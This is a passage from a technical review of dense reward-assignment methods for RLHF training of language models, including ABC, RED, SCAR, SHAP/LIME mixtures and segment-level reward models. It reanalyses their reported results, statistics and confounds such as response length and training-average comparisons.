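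The film-review task gave the opposite result. Equal shares did worse than sparse reward, and the versions that used the policy's own attention only roughly matched it. Spreading the score was evidently not enough on this task, and the reward model's information about where to put it is what helped. In a sweep over the mixing weight β, with ten runs at each setting, average reward rose steadily as more of the score followed the reward model's attention weights and was highest at or near β = 1, which fits this interpretation. Raising β also makes the reward denser, so the sweep alone can't separate the effect of placement from that of density, but the equal-share and policy-attention controls can.

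Chan and colleagues suggest that equal shares did better outside the film-review task because responses in the other tasks are usually much longer. Summarisation fits this explanation only loosely, because equal shares and sparse reward had the same average there.

### Speed and long responses

On film reviews, ABC reached the sparse runs' highest average reward in fewer than half as many training steps. Both rewards are whole-response scores, so the comparison is fair. ABC's runs also varied less across seeds and appeared to settle at a higher reward, so faster learning probably doesn't explain all of the 1.11-point gap.

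Chan and colleagues tested whether longer responses make a sparse reward harder to learn from by forcing the reviews into four length ranges: 20–30, 40–60, 90–110 and 140–160 tokens. At the shorter lengths, the results resembled those of the main experiment. As the responses grew longer, the sparse runs became less stable and often moved away from a good policy after finding one. The average for sparse reward fell mainly because more runs failed. The runs that succeeded generally did about as well as those with shorter responses. All the dense methods, including equal shares, stayed stable at every length.

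In this test, equal shares improved reliability even though they contain no information about individual tokens. A plausible reason is that the score faded less before reaching early tokens. If λ was 0.95, the first token of a 25-token response received 29% of an end-of-sequence score directly, and the first token of a 150-token response received about 0.05%. However, fading explains slow learning better than it explains runs that reach a good policy and then lose it, so something else in the training setup may have contributed to the failures.

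Chan and colleagues warn that they did not search extensively over hyperparameters and that other settings might have made the sparse runs fail less often. This matters for the forced-length test because a value of λ closer to 1 would have reduced the fading, and batches larger than the 16 responses used per update might have reduced the noise. The test shows that, under one set of PPO settings, training stayed stable over a wider range of lengths with dense rewards. It does not show whether training with a sparse reward would have been just as stable under settings chosen for long responses.

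### Reward at equal KL, and the critic's loss

A method could also reach a higher reward by moving further from the reference model. To check for this, Chan and colleagues plotted average reward against KL divergence during training. ABC had the higher reward at almost every divergence, so its advantage didn't come only from moving further.

ABC's reward and divergence rose together fairly smoothly, whereas divergence in the sparse runs overshot and then fell back, making a hook in the curve. Such an overshoot could end a run too soon if training is set to stop when divergence exceeds a limit. Early stopping was off in these experiments, so it can't have caused the gap.

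The plot's vertical axis is still the score that PPO was training to increase, so the plot doesn't establish whether the text was better. Two policies can be equally far from the reference model while one has learned to exploit more of the reward model's mistakes.

In the dialogue task, the critic's loss was much lower under ABC. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the denser reward reduces the variance of the critic's targets, so the critic learns faster and gives the policy better advantage estimates. They may be right, but the smaller targets alone would also lower the loss. A fairer test would compare how well each critic ranks unfinished responses by their eventual score.

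### What the GPT-4 judge preferred

Another comparison of the dialogue models used AlpacaEval instead of the training reward. In this benchmark, a version of GPT-4 chooses between two answers to each of 805 instructions. It chose the ABC model's answer over the sparse-reward model's 69.32 ± 1.62% of the time.

The ± value matches one standard error. If each instruction counts as a win or a loss, the standard error is

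$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6932 \times 0.3068}{805}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points, and AlpacaEval's own leaderboard lists the same value for models that win about 70% of the time. A 95% interval is therefore about twice as wide, from roughly 66% to 72.5%. That is still far above 50%, so the choice of instructions is unlikely to explain the result. But the standard error covers only variation between instructions. It doesn't show how much the win rate would change if Chan and colleagues trained both models again with new seeds.

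Length is a more serious concern. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate from 50% to 64%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. Chan and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.93 with human judgements, which is the documentation's figure for the benchmark without its length correction. With the correction, the figure is 0.98. They don't report the length of the two models' answers. If ABC's answers were longer, part of the preference for them could be due to length.

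The judge also never evaluated the equal-share model, so the most interesting comparison, ABC against equal shares, is missing. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the result. The 0.77-point gap between ABC and sparse reward corresponds to a preference of about 68%, close to the judge's figure, while the 0.11-point gap between ABC and equal shares corresponds to about 53%. These gaps are training averages, not differences between final models, so the agreement with the judge may be partly luck. Still, they suggest that equal shares would have produced much of the improvement the judge found.

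### Shares of one sign

Attention weights can't be negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the whole score. If a good response contains one bad sentence, ABC rewards that sentence too, and rewards it more if it received more attention. Chan and colleagues point out that a response with both good and bad parts may have a score near zero, which makes all of its shares small. They mention attribution methods that could assign negative credit but need much more computation.

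The sign of each token's share of the score can also depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. In the dialogue task, where average rewards were around 6, subtracting 7 from every score would make most shares negative without changing how the model ranks responses. In a sparse run, the critic can learn this shift and cancel it. Under ABC, the subtraction changes each token's reward by 7 times its attention share, which depends on tokens the policy writes later. The subtraction could therefore change an ABC run.

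Better optimisation of an imperfect reward model may also lead to more over-optimisation. Chan and colleagues saw no more over-optimisation with ABC than with sparse reward, but they say they did not explore the question fully.

### Reruns of the equal-share control

Some later studies that used ABC as a baseline did not reproduce its gain, and in tests by Li and colleagues it scored below plain PPO. The equal-share results have also proved unstable. Cao and colleagues reran the film-review and dialogue tasks with the original ABC code, averaging over five seeds, and on both tasks equal shares and sparse reward ranked in the opposite order from the original results. Equal shares scored 7.73 against 6.86 for sparse reward on film reviews, and 6.17 against 6.93 in dialogue.

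Part of the reversal could come from differences in how performance was measured. Cao and colleagues scored the trained policies on test prompts after convergence, whereas Chan and colleagues averaged over training. A method that learns quickly but levels off early can have a higher training average and still finish with a lower score. If that happened in dialogue, the 86% figure describes how much of ABC's early advantage equal shares achieved, not how much of any lasting improvement. The film-review gap is also uncertain, because the sparse result in the rerun has a reported spread of ±0.86, almost as large as the gap. For summarisation, Cao and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the published results and switched to the implementation by Huang and colleagues.

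## Tests of other ways to split a frozen reward model's score

Attention is one way to estimate how much each token contributed to a reward model's score. Three groups have tried other methods without changing the reward model. If dense rewards work because they assign credit accurately, a more accurate method should produce a better language model.

### Three allocation rules and what they cost

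Li and colleagues call their prefix-difference method RED, short for reward redistribution:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

RED needs no extra reward-model calls, because a single reading of the finished response yields every prefix score.

SCAR (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards), by Cao and colleagues, uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings by averaging what each member adds on arrival, over every order in which the members could have joined. In SCAR the members are $N$ units of text, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. Write $v(S)$ for the reward model's score when only the units in $S$ remain and blanks fill the other positions. Unit $i$ then receives

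$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \text{units without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

paid at the unit's last token. The shares add up to the full score. An exact calculation takes $2^N$ reward-model calls, or about $9 \times 10^{15}$ for a 53-token summary split into single tokens. Cao and colleagues use an approximation, the Owen value, which sorts the units into nested groups and keeps the other groups whole while it varies the members of one. The number of calls then grows with $N^2$, which is about 2,800 for the same summary.

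A third approach comes from Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. They start from SHAP and LIME, two standard tools for explaining a model's output. Both tools mask different sets of tokens, score each altered copy, and fit a linear model whose coefficient $\phi_t$ estimates the effect of token $t$. Koo and colleagues convert the coefficients into positive shares and mix them with the end-of-sequence reward:

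$$\tilde r_t = R(x,y)\left[\sum_k w_k \frac{e^{\phi_{k,t}}}{\sum_i e^{\phi_{k,i}}} + w_0\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\right], \qquad w_0 + \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $k$ runs over the attribution methods in the mix. Each altered copy costs one reward-model call. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the weights: it trains the policy briefly with one set of weights, records the reward on validation prompts, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next set. Koo and colleagues ran 25 such trials, with 2,000 training samples in total, before the main run.

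Converting the coefficients into positive shares discards their signs. When the score is positive, a token that lowered it still gets a positive reward, only a smaller one. When the score is negative, the ordering reverses and the most helpful token gets the largest penalty. Negative scores should have been uncommon in the tests, where average scores were between 4 and 7.

SCAR keeps the signs, but dividing credit fairly after the response is written is not the same as computing an advantage. As an invented example, suppose a reward model scores an empty response at 0, "not" at −0.2, "bad" at −1.0, "good" at 1.0, "not bad" at 0.6 and "not good" at −0.8. The policy has written "not" and must choose the second word.

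| Second word | Score of the phrase | Prefix difference for the second word | Shapley share for the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| good | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The Shapley share for "bad" averages its effect after "not" (+0.8) with its effect on its own (−1.0), even though the policy has already written "not" by that point. PPO would therefore favour "not good", the worse phrase, just as it can favour the worse response under attention shares. Keeping some of the score at the end helps. Cao and colleagues left 20% there in their review and dialogue tasks, and doing the same here would give "bad" 0.04 and "good" 0.00. Grouping words into phrases would also help here, since a parser would probably put "not" and the adjective in one unit.

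### RED on chat prompts

Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same PPO settings in every arm, with λ = 0.95 and a KL weight of 0.02 except in the safety task. The main test used Nectar, a set of chat prompts with seven ranked responses each. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, which had been fine-tuned only by imitation.

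| Base model | Method | Mean reward-model score | GPT-4 wins | Ties | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 1.455 | 33.5% | 35.0% | 31.5% | +2.0 |
| | PPO with ABC | −0.428 | 28.5% | 30.5% | 31.5% | −3.0 |
| | PPO with RED | 3.475 | 59.5% | 20.0% | 20.5% | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | PPO | 3.965 | 38.0% | 36.5% | 25.5% | +12.5 |
| | PPO with ABC | 2.482 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 52.5% | −24.5 |
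| | PPO with RED | 5.625 | 44.5% | 24.0% | 31.5% | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.155 | 28.5% | 49.5% | 22.0% | +6.5 |
| | PPO with RED | 4.504 | 33.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% | +5.0 |

The last column is a recount from the published percentages. RED has the highest win rate with all three base models, and Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. But a win rate also rises when ties turn into wins and losses in equal numbers. With LLaMA3-8B, RED's win rate is 6.5 points higher than plain PPO's, and its loss rate is 6 points higher. With Qwen2.5-7B, its win rate is 5 points higher and its loss rate 6.5 points higher. Only LLaMA-7B shows a clear gain over PPO in this recount.

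In an appendix to the same paper, GPT-4 chose directly between RED's answers and plain PPO's. RED won 33.0% and lost 19.5% with LLaMA-7B, and won 41.0% and lost 29.0% with LLaMA3-8B, for margins of 13.5 and 12.0 points. So the recount may understate RED's benefit for LLaMA3-8B, and the 37-point difference in margins probably overstates its benefit for LLaMA-7B. All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 prompts. With so few prompts, sampling alone can shift a margin by about ten points. The appendix has no direct comparison for Qwen2.5-7B.

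RED has higher reward-model scores than PPO with every base model. For LLaMA-7B, though, part of RED's lead on the test prompts comes from an unusual drop in PPO's score, from 2.156 on the training prompts to 1.455 on the test prompts. RED scored 3.345 and 3.475, so its lead grew from 1.19 to 2.02.

Two features of the set-up make these results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues built the reward model's training pairs from Nectar's rankings, which GPT-4 produced, so the judge and the reward model share a source of preferences. RED also moved further from the reference model. Its KL divergence rose steeply early in training, and methods with higher reward also had higher divergence, so the runs were not compared at equal KL.

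People also preferred RED. Twenty participants each answered ten questions that asked them to pick the best of three responses to a Nectar prompt. They chose RED's response 42.0% of the time, plain PPO's 23.5% and the starting model's 20.0%.

### Summaries and safety

On the TL;DR Reddit summaries, RED's benefit again depended on the base model. As judged by GPT-4, the margin over the starting model rose from +15.0 with PPO to +33.0 with RED for LLaMA-7B, and from +31.0 to +44.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. For LLaMA3-8B, the margin fell from +59.5 to +57.0 and the win rate from 79.0% to 78.5%. When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly, RED led by 8.0 points with LLaMA-7B and 5.5 with LLaMA3-8B.

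LLaMA-7B had the largest gain in GPT-4's judgement, but its average reward-model score rose only from 0.218 to 0.222. Such a small increase seems unlikely to explain an 18-point change in margin, so some of that change probably reflects noise or a quality that the reward model doesn't measure.

RED had an extra setting to tune, the fraction of the score kept as an end-of-sequence reward. Li and colleagues kept half for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on TL;DR. They advise running several experiments to find the best fraction, and they report no comparable search for PPO or ABC.

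The SafeRLHF task has two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, called the cost model. RED splits each score separately. Li and colleagues combined the two either as a weighted sum, half of the helpfulness score minus half of the cost, or by the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on harm during training. They ran these tests only on the two LLaMA models.

| Base model and combination | Helpfulness score, PPO → RED | Cost score, PPO → RED | Safe rate, PPO → RED | GPT-4 wins minus losses, PPO → RED |
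|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, weighted sum | 1.675 → 1.714 | 0.674 → 0.406 | 50.3% → 54.9% | +9.0 → +14.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, Lagrangian | 1.382 → 1.549 | −0.184 → −0.280 | 67.2% → 67.3% | +27.5 → +33.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, weighted sum | 14.870 → 14.242 | −0.445 → −0.766 | 58.2% → 65.3% | +12.0 → +19.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Lagrangian | 15.363 → 16.571 | 0.033 → −0.102 | 51.6% → 57.3% | +11.5 → +10.5 |

Lower cost is better, and RED lowered it in all four rows. In the third row, RED's helpfulness fell below even the starting model's 14.423. The weighted sum of the two scores, which both runs were trained to increase, works out to 7.66 for PPO and 7.50 for RED. GPT-4 still preferred RED, probably because it was instructed to put harmlessness first. When RLOO, an algorithm that has no critic, was used instead of PPO, RED raised helpfulness but cut the safe rate from 44.2% to 37.0%.

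### Noise in the shares

If RED works because it credits the right tokens, spoiling the credit should remove the benefit. Li and colleagues tried this on Nectar by adding random noise to the reward of every token except the last, then subtracting the sum of the noise from the last token's reward, so that the total stayed the same. They scaled the noise to the standard deviation of each response's own token rewards. At the highest setting the noise was as large as the variation in the rewards themselves, and RED still earned more reward than the end-of-sequence run. (The paper's text names LLaMA as the base model for this test, while the figure's caption names LLaMA3.)

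The result fits the paper's claim that redistribution need not be optimal to be useful, but it doesn't show that accurate credit is irrelevant. The added noise didn't depend on which token the policy had chosen, so its effect on the update averages to zero over many samples. Even at the highest noise setting, the policy was still learning from a noisier version of RED's credit. The test therefore shows that RED tolerates random errors. It didn't include systematic errors, such as always giving full stops too much credit, which don't average out.

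A sharper control would shuffle RED's shares among the tokens of each response. Shuffling keeps the total and the size of each reward but removes the information about which token should get which reward, so every token gets an equal share on average. If the shuffled version did as well as RED, spreading the score across tokens would explain the gain. Li and colleagues report neither this control nor plain equal shares.

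The closest substitute is the ABC run, which also spread the whole score over the tokens. On Nectar it ended with a lower reward than the sparse run for both LLaMA models, so density alone was not enough there. Together with the noise test, this suggests that the credit can be imprecise but has to be roughly right on average. The inference is weak because ABC differs from RED in other ways and can put so much credit near the end that its reward is hardly dense.

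Li and colleagues also asked 20 annotators whether RED's token rewards picked out the important words, and the annotators judged 97% of the examples reasonable. They saw no deliberately wrong rewards for comparison, so it is unclear how many wrong ones they would have accepted.

RED leaves the prompt's own prefix score out of the total. In another variant, Li and colleagues spread that score equally over the tokens, so that each response's total matched the original score exactly. On test prompts the variant scored 2.772, against 3.475 for ordinary RED and 1.455 for PPO. They take the difference from ordinary RED as evidence that omitting the prompt's score helps, but on training prompts the two versions scored practically the same (3.339 and 3.345), so variation between runs or prompts is at least as likely an explanation. The variant does show that RED's lead over PPO in this test didn't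 depend on a changed total.

### Shapley shares

Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on film reviews, Reddit summaries and dialogue, using finer units for short responses and coarser ones for long responses. The review and dialogue tasks reused the models and code of the ABC study. For summaries they trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B against a reward model of the same size, which agreed with human choices on about 74% of validation comparisons. Zhang, one of SCAR's authors, later published the full set of test scores, which includes the equal-share reruns:

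| Task | Sparse reward | Equal shares | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR scored highest on every task, and its training curves rose faster. This is better evidence that placement matters than the RED experiments provide, because SCAR was tested alongside equal shares. On summaries, equal shares added only 0.08 to the sparse result, while SCAR added 2.75. In dialogue, SCAR was the only method to score above the sparse reward, with equal shares and ABC both scoring below it.

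Some of the ± values may measure something narrower than the variation between trained models, because five PPO runs with different seeds would be unlikely to agree to within 0.01.

On summaries, SCAR's advantage was much smaller in the judge's comparisons than the reward model's scores predict. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its 2.75-point lead over the sparse run means that people would prefer its summaries about 94% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing 1,000 summaries in random order, preferred them 61.2% of the time. Against ABC, the formula predicts about 82%, and the judge preferred SCAR's summaries 60.3% of the time. Because the judge's two rates are almost equal, most of ABC's 1.25-point reward gain over the sparse run seems not to have affected its preferences. In dialogue, where the reward gap was modest, SCAR was preferred over the sparse run 56.3% of the time, close to the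 predicted 59%.

A reward increase that barely changes the judge's verdicts may be over-optimisation. Cao and colleagues argue against this with a plot of reward against KL divergence, in which SCAR reached a higher reward than the sparse runs at the same divergence. The plot covers only film reviews, not summaries, where the mismatch between reward and the judge's verdicts is largest.

SCAR's extra reward-model calls slow training. On one A100 GPU, 1,000 training steps on the summary task took 48 hours with single tokens as units and 7 hours with phrases. The two versions earned similar rewards per step. Per GPU hour, the token version earned less than ABC, while the phrase version earned more than all the baselines. These reward comparisons use one run per method because repeating the token-level run would have taken too much GPU time.

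### Learned mixtures of attributions

For dialogue, Koo and colleagues used the same policy and reward model as the ABC study. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback, another set of instructions, with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. A version of GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are length-controlled (statistically corrected for response length).

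| Reward | Dialogue: score | Dialogue: win rate | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – |
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention (ABC) | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weights | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, learned weights | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
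| SHAP, LIME and attention, learned weights | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

The runs with fixed weights are the fairer comparison with sparse reward. They distributed 80% of the score according to the attributions and used no search. On dialogue, SHAP and LIME earned slightly less reward than the sparse run but had higher win rates. Koo and colleagues read this as a sign that the denser rewards avoid over-optimisation. They suspect that the sparse run over-optimised, because it lost to its starting model overall. But on the helpfulness part of the benchmark alone, the sparse model won 56.34 ± 4.03% of the time, so its apparent failure depends on which prompts are counted.

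SCAR's dialogue experiment and Koo and colleagues' SHAP experiment with fixed weights both used Shapley-type attributions and the same policy and reward model, and both redistributed 80% of the score. SCAR beat sparse reward by 0.38 points, while SHAP fell short of it by 0.03. The results may differ because Koo and colleagues' conversion removes negative credit and SCAR keeps it, although the training runs also differed in other ways.

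Learned weights gave the best results, but Koo and colleagues chose them by validation reward over 25 trials and resumed training from the best checkpoint. The sparse run didn't have this advantage, and it might also have improved with 25 trials over its learning rate or KL weight. The three-way mixture did worse than the pair, even though the search could have set the extra weight to zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to too few trials for a larger search space, which means the search didn't reliably find good weights.

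The evidence is even weaker on UltraFeedback. Sparse PPO raised the reward-model score by only 0.01, and the best mixture raised it by 0.17. All nine dense variants that Koo and colleagues tested beat the sparse run's win rate on dialogue, but only five did on UltraFeedback.

### Why ABC helped in some studies and hurt in others

All of these studies used ABC as a baseline, and their results for it are mixed. The table lists ABC's reward minus the sparse run's. Most cells can be compared only by sign because the reward models differ.

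| Study | Film reviews | Summaries | Helpfulness dialogue | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | +1.11 | +0.15 | +0.77 | – |
| Cao and colleagues | +1.62 | +1.25 | −0.34 | – |
| Koo and colleagues | – | – | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | – | −0.07 | – | −1.88 |
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA3-8B | – | −0.20 | – | −1.48 |

Li and colleagues suggest that attention misguides the policy because it doesn't capture what raised or lowered the score. That is plausible, since attention weights are never negative, but it can't be the full explanation. Three of the studies trained the same policy against the same reward model on helpfulness dialogue and still reported effects in different directions.

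As with equal shares, the studies may disagree because one compares training averages and another compares converged models. Koo and colleagues' sparse run also ended at 5.94, not far above the starting model's 5.40, whereas Cao and colleagues' reached 6.93. If ABC learns faster but levels off lower, that would explain why it beat sparse reward in Chan and colleagues' and Koo and colleagues' tests but lost to it in Cao and colleagues'. Differences in tuning or random seeds could also explain the results.

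The large losses on Nectar occurred in runs with different base models, a different codebase and often longer responses, up to 1,024 tokens including the prompt. ABC's sensitivity to the reward model's zero point may also have contributed. The starting LLaMA-7B model averaged −1.845 on Nectar, and splitting a negative score gives tokens negative rewards, which favours stopping early. But the starting LLaMA3-8B model averaged +2.513 and ABC still finished slightly below that, so negative scores could explain at most one of the two failures.

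ABC also ranked differently under the judge and the reward model. On TL;DR with LLaMA-7B, ABC earned less reward than plain PPO, but its margin over the starting model in GPT-4's judgments was +21.5, compared with +15.0 for PPO. Whether ABC failed as a baseline in that test depends on which measure one trusts.

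## Comparisons that retrain the reward model to score tokens or segments

Rules such as RED rely on a frozen reward model's scores for unfinished responses, which are unreliable because the model was trained only on finished ones. Several groups have instead trained new reward models to score tokens or segments. Some of their reported gains are large, but each comparison changes both where in the response the reward arrives and which responses earn the most reward, so it can't isolate the effect of density.

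*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much retraining can change a reward model's ranking of responses. The paper compares three reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. One scores whole responses, one scores tokens and one scores sentences. On RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, the whole-response model picked the better answer 78.0% of the time on average, the token model 76.4% and the sentence model 80.7%. On reasoning prompts, the sentence model scored 88.9% and the whole-response model 81.8%. A policy trained with the sentence model might therefore improve even if the whole reward arrived at the last token.

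### From whole-response preferences to unit scores

The training data are still comparisons between whole responses, so the model has to combine its unit scores into one number before the Bradley-Terry loss can use them. If a response has $T$ units with scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the usual choice is the average:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)\big).$$

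Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* that summing token scores is a poor choice for text because, if all scores are positive, the sum favours long responses. Ten tokens at 0.6 add up to 6, while five tokens at 0.9 add up to only 4.5. Averaging ranks the shorter response higher. In their summarisation tests, the average did slightly better than the sum on every measure.

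However, the loss constrains only the average score. Three segments scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 produce the same loss as three segments scored 0.5 each. Segments get different scores because a single network has to fit a very large number of comparisons, so a phrase that occurs mostly in preferred responses tends to get a high score. But the loss does not guarantee that a unit's score measures that unit's own contribution.

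There is also a question of what the scores mean. The reward model reads from left to right, so its output at the end of a unit reflects all the text up to that point. Three groups have started from similar outputs and used them in three different ways:

- Yin and colleagues treat each output as the reward for its segment and let PPO add the rewards up.
- Qiu and colleagues argue that the output describes the whole prefix, so they subtract the previous output from it, much as RED does with a frozen model.
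- Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, treat each output as a Q-value, which already includes the future, so they don't add anything up.

Suppose the reward model outputs 0 for the prompt alone and 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 after four successive tokens or segments. The rewards total 2.4 if each output is used as a reward, but 0.8 if each reward is the change from the previous output. If the outputs are used as Q-values, each one is the whole training signal for its own token or segment, apart from the KL penalty and a baseline. An averaging loss doesn't determine which use is right, because it only compares averages of the outputs.

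Yin and colleagues train the reward model on the average segment score, but PPO maximises the sum. Three segments at 1.0 have a higher average than six at 0.6, but a lower sum (3.0 against 3.6). PPO could therefore favour the response that the reward model ranks lower, unless a later step removes the incentive to add segments.

### The segment method

Yin and colleagues split a response into segments wherever the next token is hard to predict. Tokens are usually easier to predict within a phrase than at the start of a new one. They measure this difficulty by the entropy of a language model's predictions, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. A token starts a new segment if the entropy there exceeds 1.75 for the Phi models or 2.0 for Llama. The predictions come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the rule stays the same as the policy is trained.

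The same code produces the baselines. A cutoff of 0 makes every token its own segment, and a cutoff of 1,000 makes the whole response a single segment. All the reward models learn from the same roughly 700,000 public comparisons, and all PPO runs use prompts from UltraFeedback.

During PPO, the segment model scores every segment of a sampled response, and two further steps follow. The first is normalisation. PPO code for whole-response rewards commonly subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, with both calculated beforehand on a reference dataset. For segments, Yin and colleagues make both depend on the position in the response. If a segment is number $t$ out of $T$, its position is $p = t/T$, and

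$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma, \qquad r \leftarrow \frac{r - \text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}.$$

They fit the four constants to segment scores from 60,000 sampled comparisons. Their reason is that opening segments, often greetings or other set phrases, tend to score low. Using a single mean for all segments would give nearly every opening a negative score and might teach the policy to leave openings out.

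The second step splits each segment's normalised reward evenly over its tokens. A reward of 0.6 for a twelve-token segment becomes 0.05 per token.

The PPO runs use OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, mostly at its default settings, with a KL weight of β = 0.01. The critic starts from the same language model as the policy, not from the reward model, so its first outputs aren't the reward model's prefix scores. The arms differ in one setting, the limit on how far the critic's predictions may move in an update, which is 0.25 for token and segment rewards and 0.2 for the sequence reward. The KL weight is the same in every arm, but a sum of several normalised segment rewards can be larger than one normalised score, and the same β then restrains the policy less.

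### Sequence, token and segment rewards compared

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user questions, and a judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4. Length is the average number of characters per AlpacaEval answer.

| Starting model | Rewarded unit | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
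| Phi-3-mini | None (starting model) | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| | Sequence | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| | Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| | Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 |
| | Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | None (starting model) | 14.93 | 10.19 | 1,271 | 14.5 |
| | Sequence | 19.39 | 14.78 | 1,542 | 19.5 |
| | Token | 22.48 | 19.25 | 1,687 | 23.2 |
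| | Segment | 26.19 | 23.85 | 1,795 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | None (starting model) | 16.31 | 9.50 | 1,221 | 10.4 |
| | Sequence | 21.20 | 20.99 | 2,218 | 18.7 |
| | Token | 23.84 | 20.87 | 1,744 | 26.0 |
| | Segment | 25.11 | 28.57 | 2,264 | 30.4 |

Segment rewards have the highest win rate on every measure for all three models. Their length-controlled win rate is higher than the sequence reward's by 4.0 points on Phi-3-mini, 6.8 on Phi-3.1-mini and 3.9 on Llama-3-8B. Longer answers don't explain much of this on Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B, where models trained with segment rewards write answers that are 2% to 4% longer. On Phi-3.1-mini the answers are 16% longer, but the length correction should remove most of the advantage that comes from length.

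Token rewards are less consistent. They beat the sequence reward on both benchmarks for Phi-3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, which had preference training before PPO, they gain only 0.77 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and lose 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 27% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 0.77-point gain could be noise. The 1.3-point gap between segments and tokens on Llama-3-8B could be noise as well. Yin and colleagues report one figure per method and no spread over repeated training runs, so the larger gaps are uncertain too.

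The sentence variant shows why the length correction matters. Its answers average 2,626 characters, 21% more than the sequence run's. Its raw win rate is nearly 4 points higher, but its length-controlled win rate is 1.5 points lower. These "sentences" can end at commas and colons, so many are clauses.

Yang and colleagues updated their earlier paper in January 2025, adding a fourth starting model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. The paper shares two authors with the segment study. With the new model, token rewards scored 45.81% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 40.77% for the sequence reward, and 49.3% against 36.6% on Arena-Hard. Token rewards clearly beat the sequence reward on three of the four starting models, but each comparison changes the reward model as well as the placement of the reward.

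### Separating the reward model from the placement

Yin and colleagues also ran two hybrids on Phi-3-mini. Together with the main runs, these form a two-by-two design. The entries are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

| What the reward model learned to score | Reward given once, at the end | Reward given for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 27.05 | 14.39 |
| Segments | 27.15 | 31.05 |

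When the reward is given only at the end of the response, the two reward models produce equally good policies. The segment model is therefore no better overall at scoring whole responses, at least for PPO training. Giving its scores segment by segment adds 3.9 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard, which suggests that the gain comes from where the rewards are placed.

A side result on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, fits the same reading. The starting model scored 81.6%. Both runs with the reward only at the end fell below that, to 77.8% and 78.6%, while the sentence, token and segment runs rose to 84.1%, 87.3% and 86.7%. The PPO prompts weren't specifically about maths, so the runs seem to differ in how training affected existing skills. However, the average over all six tests in that evaluation was only slightly higher for the segment reward (71.0%) than for the sequence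 reward (70.3%).

The two runs in the bottom row still differ in more than where the reward is placed. The run with the reward at the end of the sequence uses the average of the segment scores, while the rewards in the segment run add up to the sum of those scores after normalisation. The total reward therefore differs in size and in how it changes with length.

In the top right corner, using a whole-response model to reward segments produced a policy worse than the starting model, with answers averaging 691 characters, less than half the starting length. Yin and colleagues conclude that segment rewards need a segment-level model. But the failure is harder to interpret than that, because Li and colleagues' RED also takes scores for partial responses from a whole-response model, and it raised the average reward in most of their tests.

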